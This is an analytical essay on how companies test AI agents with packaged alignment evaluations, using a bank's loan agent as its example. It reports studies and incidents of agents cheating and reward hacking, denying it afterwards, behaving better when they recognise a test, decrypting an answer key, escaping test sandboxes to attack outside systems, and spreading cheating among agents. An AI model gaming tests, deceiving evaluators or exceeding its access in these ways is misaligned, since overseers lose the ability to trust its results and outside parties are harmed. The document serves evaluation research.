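The same model can also cheat at very different rates depending on the task and its instructions. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. Overall cheating fell from 33.0% with the ordinary instructions to 8.5% with the strictest, which listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. An evaluator could therefore report either number for the same models and tasks. If the bank tests its agent with a stern warning that the live version doesn't get, the test will probably understate how often the live version cheats.

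The strict instructions also shifted cheating from searching the web for solutions towards probing the test's infrastructure. Four models seemed to cheat more under these instructions, but with only 23 runs per model under each set of instructions, some of those increases could be chance.

Task difficulty also matters. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks with natural opportunities for shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step, as the bank's agent did with the employer. Simple changes that made the environment harder to exploit cut the cheating rate by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7%, which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. But models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. The suggested explanation is that training suppresses cheating only when the model can find an honest solution. An evaluation made up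 of straightforward loan files would miss this, so it should include obstacles such as an employer who never replies.

If the bank plans to run a hundred agents on a shared queue, a packaged test of one agent at a time would misstate how often the agents cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on six models, with 20,111 agents in all. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat, and 94% did when the teammate's cheat had been accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

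A record of an agent's actions is more reliable than asking the agent about them afterwards. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model in the UK institute's cybersecurity evaluations sometimes tried to cheat. The rate was 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. When questioned later, models often did not admit to cheating, and they described their actions as wrong less than half the time.

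### Models that recognise a test

All of these calculations assume that the model behaves in the test as it would in use. But a model might detect signs that it is being tested, such as an applicant called John Doe, a records system with only three customers, or a request that looks designed to tempt it. If it then behaves better than usual, the evaluation will overstate how well it behaves in use.

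Suppose an agent cheats in 10% of runs when it believes the work is real, and never when it suspects a test. If it recognizes 90% of the test scenarios as tests, it cheats in 10% of the rest, so the evaluation measures a cheating rate of 1% when the rate in real use is 10%. More runs would only make the 1% estimate more precise. A perfect judge wouldn't correct it either, since the agent did behave well in nearly all the graded runs.

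A model may behave more carefully in situations that look like tests than it does elsewhere, even without a plan to deceive anyone. Training may simply have rewarded careful behaviour in those situations.

There is good evidence from 2026 that models reason about being graded. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, reviews this evidence and finds that agents explicitly reason about fooling the grader. It cites a March 2026 report by Russell Coleman of Anthropic on Claude Opus 4.6 and BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. The model came to suspect that it was being evaluated, worked out which evaluation it was in, then found and decrypted the answer key.

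That episode shows that a model can recognize a test without being told and act on that knowledge. In this case it behaved worse, by looking for the answers. For a safety evaluation, it would be more troubling if a model behaved better, which is harder to detect because nobody has a reason to investigate a good result.

Another incident, in July 2026, showed that testing an agent can cause harm outside the test. During a cybersecurity benchmark, OpenAI agents escaped from an offline test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages, looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. The bank's agent is far less skilled and has fewer tools, but if the analyst tests it on live systems, a false income entry goes into a real applicant's file.

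The bank can make its tests harder for the model to recognise by building them from copies of past loan files, with the names changed and the usual clutter left in. It cannot be sure that this has worked, because the model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

The bank can also monitor the agent in real use, where there is no test to recognise, and Google's service includes monitors for this. But the judge's error rates then apply to everything the agent does. With the rates in the earlier example and 100,000 uses a year, the bank would get 2,780 alerts, or about 53 a week. Someone would have to read them all to find the 800 that were real.

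## How teams use packaged evaluations of language models

An evaluation that produces 53 alerts a week helps the bank only if someone reads the alerts and can act on them. Researchers have begun to ask product teams how they handle such results, but the studies cover language-model testing in general and do not examine Bedrock or Foundry customers separately.

### Four people at one platform

Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, interviewed four people who work at or with the same e-commerce platform. One is in charge of the rules for red teaming, two work in compliance, and the fourth, a research scientist, decides what the red team should look for. Each spent about an hour attacking a shopping assistant with help from AI agents, then exploring a dashboard of earlier results.

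The users disagreed about which results mattered most. One focused on the category with the most failures and asked whether the model or a missing content filter was at fault. Another would escalate any privacy or fairness failure, however rare, and a third considered severity before frequency. Two of them wanted to repeat a successful attack after a repair to see whether it still worked. They also wanted to evaluate the AI agents that wrote the attacks, for example by checking whether the agents' methods were up to date.

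Interviews with four people are enough to show that these needs exist and where they come from, but not how common they are. All four specialise in responsible AI, so their answers reveal little about companies without such specialists. Three of the paper's eight authors work at eBay, so the participants may have been commenting on colleagues' work. The interviews also did not track any finding through to a fix or a release.

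### Ready-made tests or their own

Larger studies suggest that most teams write their own tests. In mid-2024, Harvey, Sheng and colleagues interviewed 12 people in North America and Europe whose job was to test language-model systems for representational harms, such as stereotyping or demeaning a social group (*Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, 2025). Ten had built their own tests. Researchers have published many datasets and tools for measuring these harms, but no more than two participants used any one of them.

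Every participant had rejected a published test because it did not fit their product. One had examined a dataset meant to reveal gender bias in hate speech detectors and found that many samples merely contained gendered words. Half were uncomfortable using any public dataset, because a model may have seen the answers during training. Some participants could not use outside tools because they could not send customers' data to them, and some had no time to search for a test that probably existed.

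Harvey and colleagues warn against treating these counts as rates. They emailed 73 likely candidates without an introduction and interviewed only one of them, so frustrated people may be overrepresented among the 12 interviewees.

In *Results-Actionability Gap*, Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a more varied group. Between February and May 2025 they interviewed 19 practitioners in fields including healthcare, law and education. Most of the practitioners built products on another company's model.

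| How they tested | Practitioners (of 19) |
|---|---|
| Feedback from users | 17 |
| Review by experts in the subject | 15 |
| Automated tests of any kind | 13 |
| Informal trials, or "vibe checks" | 12 |
| A judge model, as one kind of automated test | 3 |

Some teams looked at public leaderboards when choosing a model, but none ran a full benchmark suite on the finished product. Informal testing could still be methodical. For example, the developer of a creative writing assistant ran the same prompt for different characters, judged whether each line sounded like the character, and recorded marks in a large spreadsheet.

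Teams with agents also rarely used standard tests. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams whose agents were in use or on trial between April and November 2025. Fifteen had no benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with expected results) and relied on user feedback, monitoring and comparisons of different versions in use. The other five had built their own.

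This looks like the opposite of what happened with fairness toolkits. In the think-aloud study by Deng and colleagues, most participants pasted in tutorial code, and five changed the type of problem they were solving to suit the software. But Deng and colleagues gave people a toolkit and asked them to use it, whereas the language-model interviewers asked people to describe their jobs.

When researchers gave language-model practitioners a ready-made tool, the practitioners also accepted many of its suggestions. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), nine practitioners tried a prototype that proposes criteria for grading a model's outputs and then writes the checks. Six began by letting it generate the criteria, though participants then deleted some and added one or two of their own. The tool also chose whether each check would use code or a judge model. Participants usually kept its choice,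 even in the rare cases where it made no sense, such as using a judge model to count words. The contrast with the fairness studies may therefore be due in large part to how the researchers set up the work.

The studies differ more convincingly in how many measures people used. Twelve of the 30 participants in Balayn and colleagues' study computed every fairness metric on offer, while van der Maden and colleagues found that practitioners chose a few measures they could act on. The effort involved may explain this, since a toolkit can calculate another fairness metric with almost no extra work, but someone has to reread the chatbot's answers to judge another quality.

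A test that a team writes itself fits the product better than a published one, but it can miss problems its author didn't think of. Some of the 19 practitioners found it hard to imagine what users would ask, or tested only the "happy path", where everything goes as the designer intended. An analyst at the bank who has never been refused a loan might not think of the questions a refused applicant would ask.

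### Checking the judge against people

Teams that use a judge model usually have people check outputs too. In a survey that Pan and colleagues ran alongside their interviews, 31 people said how they evaluated agents already in use or on trial. Of these, 74% relied on people, 52% used a judge model and 39% did both, so about 12 of the roughly 16 respondents who used a judge model also had human checks.

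All the interviewed teams that used a judge combined it with human review. In the procedure the paper describes, the judge outputs a confidence level for each response, and experts review the low-confidence cases and a random sample of the rest. The random sample is essential because reviewing only the low-confidence cases would miss the answers that the judge gets wrong with high confidence.

Checking a judge in this way assumes that people know what they want, and they may not until they start grading. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, practitioners used a prototype to grade outputs as good or bad, and it selected the checks that agreed best with their grades. The outputs were lists of well-known names picked out from tweets. Five of the nine practitioners changed their criteria as they graded, which the paper calls "criteria drift". Two at first failed any output that included something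 other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most entries were proper nouns. One of these two also mentioned twice that they had graded an output as bad only to be consistent with their earlier grades.

If the bank tunes a judge to an analyst's first ten grades, the judge may enforce a rule the analyst has since abandoned. It would be safer for the analyst to grade a batch, settle the criteria and regrade the batch before comparing the new grades with the judge's. When the researchers asked the nine practitioners whether the finished checks matched their grades, four agreed, four disagreed and one was neutral. The practitioners had at most 40 minutes with the tool, so more time might have improved the match, though according to the paper, criteria probably never settle completely.

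Some practitioners avoid LLM judges altogether. One of the 19 practitioners van der Maden and colleagues interviewed rejected them as a "black box". *Evalet* (2025) reports that practitioners who could not tell when to trust a judge often dismissed its evaluations and went back to reading outputs themselves. They lost the time a judge would have saved, and possibly some useful findings.

Novices may have the opposite problem. In the other part of their research, Park and colleagues had 71 students in one American university course attack a shopping assistant for 12 minutes with AI help and 12 minutes without it. A detector filled the role of a judge model and reported a failure in 275 of the 310 assisted attempts. The students recorded the same category of failure as the detector in 96% of those cases. They also submitted 150 of 160 AI-drafted reports unchanged.

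Despite the 96% figure, the students concluded that only 51 of their 310 attempts had succeeded in provoking a failure. The researchers used a language model to extract these final verdicts from the students' written reports. At least 224 of the detector's 275 alarms were therefore false in the students' view, yet most of those records still carried the detector's category. Perhaps the students left the label in place without thinking, or used it for the failure they had been trying to provoke. Either way, a manager who counted the labels would see about five times as many failures as the students thought they had found.

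Fairness metrics don't use a judge model, so the closest comparison for trust in judges is trust in explanation charts. Data scientists often trusted those charts because the software was popular, and very few could say what the scores meant. The product teams in the later interviews seem more suspicious of judges than the data scientists were of charts. This is probably in part because anyone can read an answer and see that its grade is wrong, but noticing a mistake in a Shapley value takes training.

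### Who reads the results

More people see the results of language-model tests than typically saw those of fairness audits. Fairness work often depended on one committed employee, who had to get colleagues to pay attention to a poor result. In contrast, 15 of the 19 participants in van der Maden and colleagues' study worked with subject experts throughout development, such as lawyers who checked legal answers. Most respondents to the fairness survey said they would involve experts in the business if a problem arose, but they were describing a hypothetical case.

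When more people read the results, they have to agree on what to measure. One practitioner called a meeting and found that designers, product managers and engineers had been "talking about completely different things". The group settled on groundedness, which is whether the customer's own documents support an answer, because it was the metric that product managers understood best and the group objected to least. Another team chose the F1 score because it gave colleagues a single number, even if they did not know how to calculate it.

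Teams that run a packaged evaluation have to decide whether the score is good. Fairness audits usually come with the 0.80 threshold, however poorly it suits the case, but the language-model teams had no comparable convention. A participant in Harvey and colleagues' study described getting a number and having to decide when it would become a problem, and one in van der Maden and colleagues' study was unsure whether 40% was good or bad. Without a convention, teams avoid a misleading pass mark but can more easily ignore a bad result.

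User feedback gives teams evidence that most bias audits lack, such as audits of loan models, where applicants have no way to tell that the model favours men. Chatbot users can report problems because they read the answers themselves. One team learned from a young Black woman that its training chatbot sounded patronizing, which nobody on the team had noticed. User feedback can also correct developers who are too strict. At another company, technical staff considered a result a bug, but the user was delighted with it. Users still cannot report errors that are hidden from them, so an applicant has no reason to complain if a bank's AI agent falsely marks their income as confirmed.

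The e-commerce platform has a more formal route from findings to repairs. Its compliance lead tracks findings through tickets and quarterly reports, and the programme manager reports to senior leaders. People in such roles can demand a repair, but four interviews at one platform cannot show how many companies have a similar route.

### Whether a bad result delays a release

The evidence on releases comes from people's accounts, because none of these researchers followed a launch decision as it happened. For *More than Marketing?* (2024), Hardy, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 19 people in the United States in September 2024 about how they used benchmarks in research, policy or product work. A low score was more likely to rule a model out than a high score was to get it approved. One participant said that when scores fell before a release, colleagues worked late to fit in a corrected version.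 But a software developer said they had never seen anyone launch a product, or decide not to, because of a benchmark.

Both accounts can be true if scores mainly affect what teams fix before a launch and seldom affect whether they launch. A drop from the previous version's score is also easier to act on than a low score alone, because the team knows what it just changed and can undo it.

Some participants in van der Maden and colleagues' study described evaluation results that had no consequences. One had asked what the team would do if groundedness was 0.5, and the best answer they got was that the team would monitor trends. When the same person asked whether the company would withdraw the product over bad scores, "no one answers". Another said that when problems came up late, teams released the product anyway and never returned to the problems. Some teams launched without any evaluation.

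Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) report related problems in *Organization Matters*, based on interviews with 17 people in China involved in or close to red teaming. They found that resistance and inertia within organisations hindered effective testing, and that subtle risks to vulnerable users could go unnoticed until after release.

The fairness studies had similar results. Participants in Balayn and colleagues' study could point out a harm, but the people who had requested the model decided whether to use it. An evaluation of groundedness or approval rates is checkbox use if the team has no plan for responding to even a very low score.

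A team that wants to fix a bad result has fewer options after a language model evaluation than after a fairness test of its own model. In van der Maden and colleagues' study, 17 of the 19 practitioners had trouble turning results into improvements. A bad answer could come from the prompt, the documents the system retrieved, the settings or the model itself, and practitioners could not tell which from a low score. Many data scientists who received fairness warnings also felt stuck, but they could at least retrain their model. A team that rents a model from a provider mostly has to work around its problems. A manager willing to delay the launch may therefore get no estimate of how long a fix will take.

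Not knowing how to reduce a harm can also discourage people from testing for it. Several of Harvey and colleagues' participants gave low priority to measuring such harms. That is a reasonable choice when time is limited, but it means that the hardest problems may never produce a bad test result that could cause a delay.

Teams can also restrict a product instead of delaying it. The teams Pan and colleagues interviewed managed unreliable agents by giving them read-only access to records or requiring a person to approve important steps. In the survey, 68% of agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened. The bank could similarly let its agent draft an income confirmation and have a clerk check the employer's reply before saving it.

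### The missing evidence on alignment evaluations

None of these studies observed a product team using a packaged alignment evaluation. Park and colleagues came closest, because their failure categories included ignoring a limit the shopper had set, such as a budget. But their participants were testing a prototype, and the four practitioners did not use it to decide on a real release.

The wider literature offers little evidence on how teams use packaged evaluations. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of five years of research, concludes that practice around generative AI "remains substantially under-studied" and that it is unclear whether earlier findings about expertise and accountability apply to the development of general-purpose models.

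The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed may have felt little need to test whether an agent cheats when nobody is watching, since a person was usually checking its work. They put quality and correctness ahead of security, which they expected to get by restricting the agent. A company that removes those restrictions to save staff time would have more reason to run such a test, but these interviews cannot show whether it would do so before or after removing them.

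## What the record predicts for alignment evaluations sold by model providers

Since nobody has yet observed a company using a packaged alignment evaluation to decide on a release, any forecast has to come from experience with similar tools. The argument for expecting similar problems has four premises:

1. Packaging a test for non-experts turns judgements about the customer's circumstances into default settings.
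2. Many customers leave those settings unexamined.
3. Alignment evaluations depend on such judgements at least as much as bias audits do.
4. Model providers face as much pressure as cloud platforms to make their tests easy to use.

If all four are true, many companies will base decisions about their agents on tests whose terms nobody at the company chose. Few products of this kind are on sale yet, so the argument is mostly about a future market.

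### Defaults and the people who keep them

The history of the fairness tools supports the link between packaging and defaults. Amazon preselected bias metrics for people who worked from menus, and IBM's AutoAI picks the groups itself. But vendors can leave judgements to the customer. DataRobot has users answer questions before it recommends a metric, and Bedrock requires customers to write their own test prompts. Both approaches add to the work that customers buy a package to avoid.

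The evidence that people keep defaults comes mostly from research sessions, in which participants pasted in tutorial code or accepted a tool's choice of judge. Product teams that work with language models seem more independent, since most of those interviewed had written their own tests. But this only slightly weakens the argument that customers will keep defaults, because few of those teams were using a package. Teams that can write good tests have less need to buy a package, so the buyers will probably include more people who accept the default settings. Vendors could settle the question by publishing how many customers change a default, but the product documents don't include that figure.

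### Does cheating mean the same thing everywhere?

Evaluating alignment might seem to need less judgement than evaluating fairness. People disagree about which fairness metric suits a loan, but no bank wants an agent that records a confirmation it never received. A provider could use the same test for all its customers in cases as clear as that.

Other cases depend on what the agent had permission to do. Suppose the employer doesn't reply, so the agent looks the applicant up on a professional networking site and finds the job listed there. One bank might see this as good initiative and another as a breach of its privacy policy. A provider that doesn't know the bank's policy can't write the correct answer into the test.

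Even professional testers have to draw this line case by case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes an exercise in which UK AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions that affected real people and organisations. UK AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, so going online was not in itself a violation, and somebody had to decide where the intended scope of the exercise ended in order to count the nine runs.

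The set-up of a test can also change its result dramatically. In Petri, Anthropic's open-source tool, an auditor model stages each scenario and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, varied the auditor and the background material it received. They were looking for reward hacking, which here meant using unintended workarounds on impossible coding tasks. Grok 4.5 got these average scores, each from 20 audits:

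| Material given to the auditor | Grok 4.5 as auditor | GPT-5.6 Sol as auditor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8 | 1.7 |
| A real codebase, for inspiration | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Grok 4.5's transcripts from a related test, with a summary of that test | 9.1 | 6.1 |

The model under test was the same in all six cases. Most of the rise in the last row came from the summary, since supplying it without transcripts had nearly the same effect. The summary probably gave the auditor a better idea of what trap to build. The rise disappeared when the researchers used another team's description of reward hacking. Neither kind of material had a consistent effect on flattery or compliance with harmful instructions.

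Petri searches for misbehaviour, so a high score means that the auditor found a way to provoke it. A low score could mean that the model behaves well or that the auditor set easy traps. The codebase lowered the score in one column, and Slater and colleagues suggest that the extra material may have made the auditor less inventive or that the more realistic setting may have made the model behave better. A bank would need to know which explanation is right, because the first would mean that the test had missed cheating and the second would mean that the agent would cheat less in real work.

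The study covered only coding agents, and no humans checked the judges' scores. It is still good evidence that alignment evaluations depend on judgements about context, possibly more than bias audits do. Changing the comparison group moved the bank's disparate impact ratio from 0.75 to 0.86, while changing the auditor's material moved Grok 4.5's score across most of the scale.

*What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) finds that a model's output changes with the interface and with access to web search. A provider that tests its model through an API may therefore miss behaviour that appears in the bank's application.

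### Pressure to make it simple

Slater and colleagues recommend trying several auditor models before relying on a result. Their main comparison for reward hacking took about 240 audits, each with up to 60 auditor turns. A vendor that wants non-experts to get an answer the same afternoon has a reason to use only one auditor and one set of scenarios.

The evidence that providers will give in to this pressure is weaker than the evidence for the other premises. Petri still requires programming, and Promptfoo needs a configuration file. The buyers of agent tests may also be security teams, which are used to complicated tools. But Microsoft's software already drafts the list of prohibited actions for customers, even though that list is the part of the test that depends most on the customer's business.

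### Reasons to expect worse

When a bank ran Clarify, it was testing a model it had built itself, and Amazon lost nothing if the model failed. A provider that sells both the agent's model and the test has a direct interest in the model passing. That interest can affect the results even if the provider doesn't rig the test, because a product team choosing between two reasonable sets of scenarios may prefer the one that doesn't alarm customers.

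The provider's judge may also be lenient towards the provider's models. In a study of medical answers, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge model ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, even when its answers rarely came first. Telling the judges who wrote each answer slightly reduced the bias, so hiding the names would not be much of a safeguard. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier work that found judges also favored other models from their own family, even when they had a grading rubric.

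*CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, provides contrary evidence. It graded the same answers with different judges, some from the same families as the models under test, and the comparison between models stayed much the same. Ranking two acceptable medical answers leaves more room for taste than deciding whether an answer endangers a child. Spotting a false income entry in a transcript may be more like judging child safety, but none of these studies tested judges on cheating by agents.

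Serious failures may also be too rare for a customer's test to find. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic found three by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth was in a set of relevant transcripts that the scan had missed. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

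All four incidents in the 481 million transcripts happened after a misconfiguration connected a supposedly offline test to the internet. Most of the transcripts gave the model no such opportunity, so four in 481 million is not a failure rate for ordinary work. A customer running 200 packaged scenarios would be very unlikely to see a similar incident unless someone had thought to include that misconfiguration.

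An AI agent may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested, a problem with no real counterpart in bias audits. An ordinary loan model gives the same applicant the same score in an audit as in a bank branch.

### Reasons to expect better

A misbehaving agent often harms the company that bought it. A bank will make bad loans if its agent invents confirmations of applicants' income, whereas a loan model that rejects too many women mostly harms the women. Buyers should therefore care more about alignment evaluations than they did about bias audits, and be more willing to act on bad results.

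That holds only for harm the buyer can see. If an agent invents a borrower's income, the borrower might default two years later, and the bank would record the default without connecting it to the agent. Some misbehaviour helps the buyer, at least for a while, as when an agent talks applicants out of complaining. Agents can also harm people and organisations other than the buyer, as happened in the UK AISI exercise.

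A customer can also read what an agent did and see that it wrote "confirmed" even though the employer never replied. Reading works well for 200 test runs but not for everything an agent does. In Anthropic's large search, the first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts. A person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 77 years to read them at a minute each, so Anthropic used Claude instead.

AI assistants could help with the set-up as well. An assistant could have asked the analyst whether 1 meant approval or refusal before running the bias audit, and it could ask what the bank's agent should do when an employer doesn't reply. This might be the most important difference from the time of the fairness studies, when such questions had to come from a specialist or a fixed menu.

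There is some evidence that AI auditors can help find hidden behaviour in models. *AuditBench* (2026) trained 14 kinds of hidden behaviour into 56 models and compared tools for finding them. The tools that performed best overall only sent prompts and read the answers, which a customer can do without seeing inside the model. But results on some models often failed to carry over to models with different training, and the paper warns that a narrow benchmark could create false confidence in a tool.

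Assistants also create problems. GPT-5.6 Sol could not complete some of Slater and colleagues' audits because its provider's safeguards flagged the requests as a possible cybersecurity risk. A provider's own assistant may miss the same problems the provider misses, and people may accept its suggestions as readily as the students testing a shopping assistant accepted AI-drafted reports.

### What expert reviewers look at

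An outside expert can ask for evidence that no dashboard contains. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's arguments that its models pose little risk of catastrophe. The latest, in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), has more than 60 pages on misalignment and divides the case into eight claims.

Anthropic claims that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has found. It bases this on its experience with earlier models and with adversarially designed training, details of how it trained the current models, and its alignment assessment. A packaged alignment evaluation would give a customer a small version of the alignment assessment and none of the other evidence.

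In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

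The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Even so, examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A bank that read only the public version would have formed too favourable an impression of the monitoring.

A safety verdict that relies on a model's limited capabilities will not last long if models keep improving. The next model could get the same score for cheating but be more dangerous because it could do more damage when it cheated, and customers could not tell this from the scores.

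METR had raised related doubts in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's case for Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, and disagreed mainly about how sensitive the alignment assessment was. The model might have recognised the tests, and the assessment had missed some minor misbehaviour, so METR suspected there was more to find. METR was also more confident because the model had already spent weeks in public use without a major incident, which is evidence a company doesn't have when deciding whether to launch a new agent.

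METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) says that, for the revised version of the Opus 4.6 report, the reviewers received answers to more than two dozen questions, a draft internal review and passages that Anthropic withheld from the public. An expert can also reject an argument, as METR (2026) did in May when it found that a section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR expected the company to publish a revision.

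Expert review has weaknesses too. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review or redacted any part of it, though METR says Anthropic made no redactions and that no conclusions changed. Anthropic later improved the terms, announcing on October 15 that it was giving six METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk team and would have no veto over their risk analysis, according to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*.

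METR had more access, but readers have to take much of its reasoning on trust. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The accompanying study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to avoid helping other AI developers.

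The bank can also learn little from a favourable review about whether its own agent invents income confirmations, because these reviews concern catastrophic harm from a provider's models. So it needs a test of its agent whatever METR finds.

### A proposal for independent audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes making reviews like METR's a regular profession. Outside auditors would use confidential information to check the safety and security claims of leading AI developers. They would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally, its information security and how it makes safety decisions.

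The proposal defines four levels of assurance, based on how much an audit takes on trust. At the lowest, AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on information from the company, and their conclusions mainly cover a particular system. This level matches the best current practice, and the proposal recommends it as a starting point for all leading developers. AAL-2, the near-term goal for the most advanced developers, requires more access to confidential information and less reliance on the company's statements. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4.

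Several parts of the proposal address weaknesses that the fairness tools shared. Auditors would set their own criteria instead of accepting the company's. They would disclose financial ties, and a separate body would audit them. Standard terms would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. Each finding would list the conditions under which it holds and expire automatically when they change.

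Brundage and colleagues warn that such audits could become "a checkbox exercise", and most of the safeguards they propose are untested. Some contributors work at organisations that assess AI companies, such as METR, and could benefit from more demand for audits. The audits would also take a lot of expert time. They could cover a few leading developers but not every lender that uses an agent, so most deployed agents would still get a self-service test or none.

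### Five predictions

These predictions are inferences from the record of earlier tools. They concern packaged alignment evaluations that model providers sell to companies without evaluation specialists.

1. **Most runs will use the provider's own scenarios and judge model.** Writing scenarios takes the expertise that these customers lack, and people in the earlier studies usually kept what a tool offered. Usage figures in which customers wrote the scenarios for most runs, or brought a judge from another company, would count against this. Bedrock, which makes customers supply the prompts, is already a partial exception.

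2. **Companies will cite a pass for model versions they never tested.** Brundage and colleagues have published the underlying worry, that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks. Extending a conclusion can be legitimate. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that its assessment of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 also applied to future models within a specified scope. A busy customer is less likely to specify one. If compliance files usually contained a new test for every change of model, or if products cancelled old passes automatically, the prediction would be wrong.

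3. **Reasonable changes to the settings will produce very different scores for the same agent, and most reports will show only one score.** Slater and colleagues have already published the first half of this for Petri. It would count against the prediction if providers routinely reported results from several auditors and sets of scenarios, and those results agreed closely.

4. **Customers who write their own scenarios will mostly test for harm to themselves.** A bank has more reason to look for invented incomes than for an agent that discourages some applicants from applying. A review of customers' scenarios that found harm to outsiders about as often as harm to the buyer would count against this.

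5. **Bad results will seldom delay a launch unless the customer decided beforehand what a failure would stop.** Practitioners described this pattern with both fairness audits and language-model tests. Company records in which failed evaluations regularly delayed or restricted agents, without any prior commitment, would count against it. This is the least certain of the five, because an agent that could lose the bank money gives even the head of lending a reason to wait.
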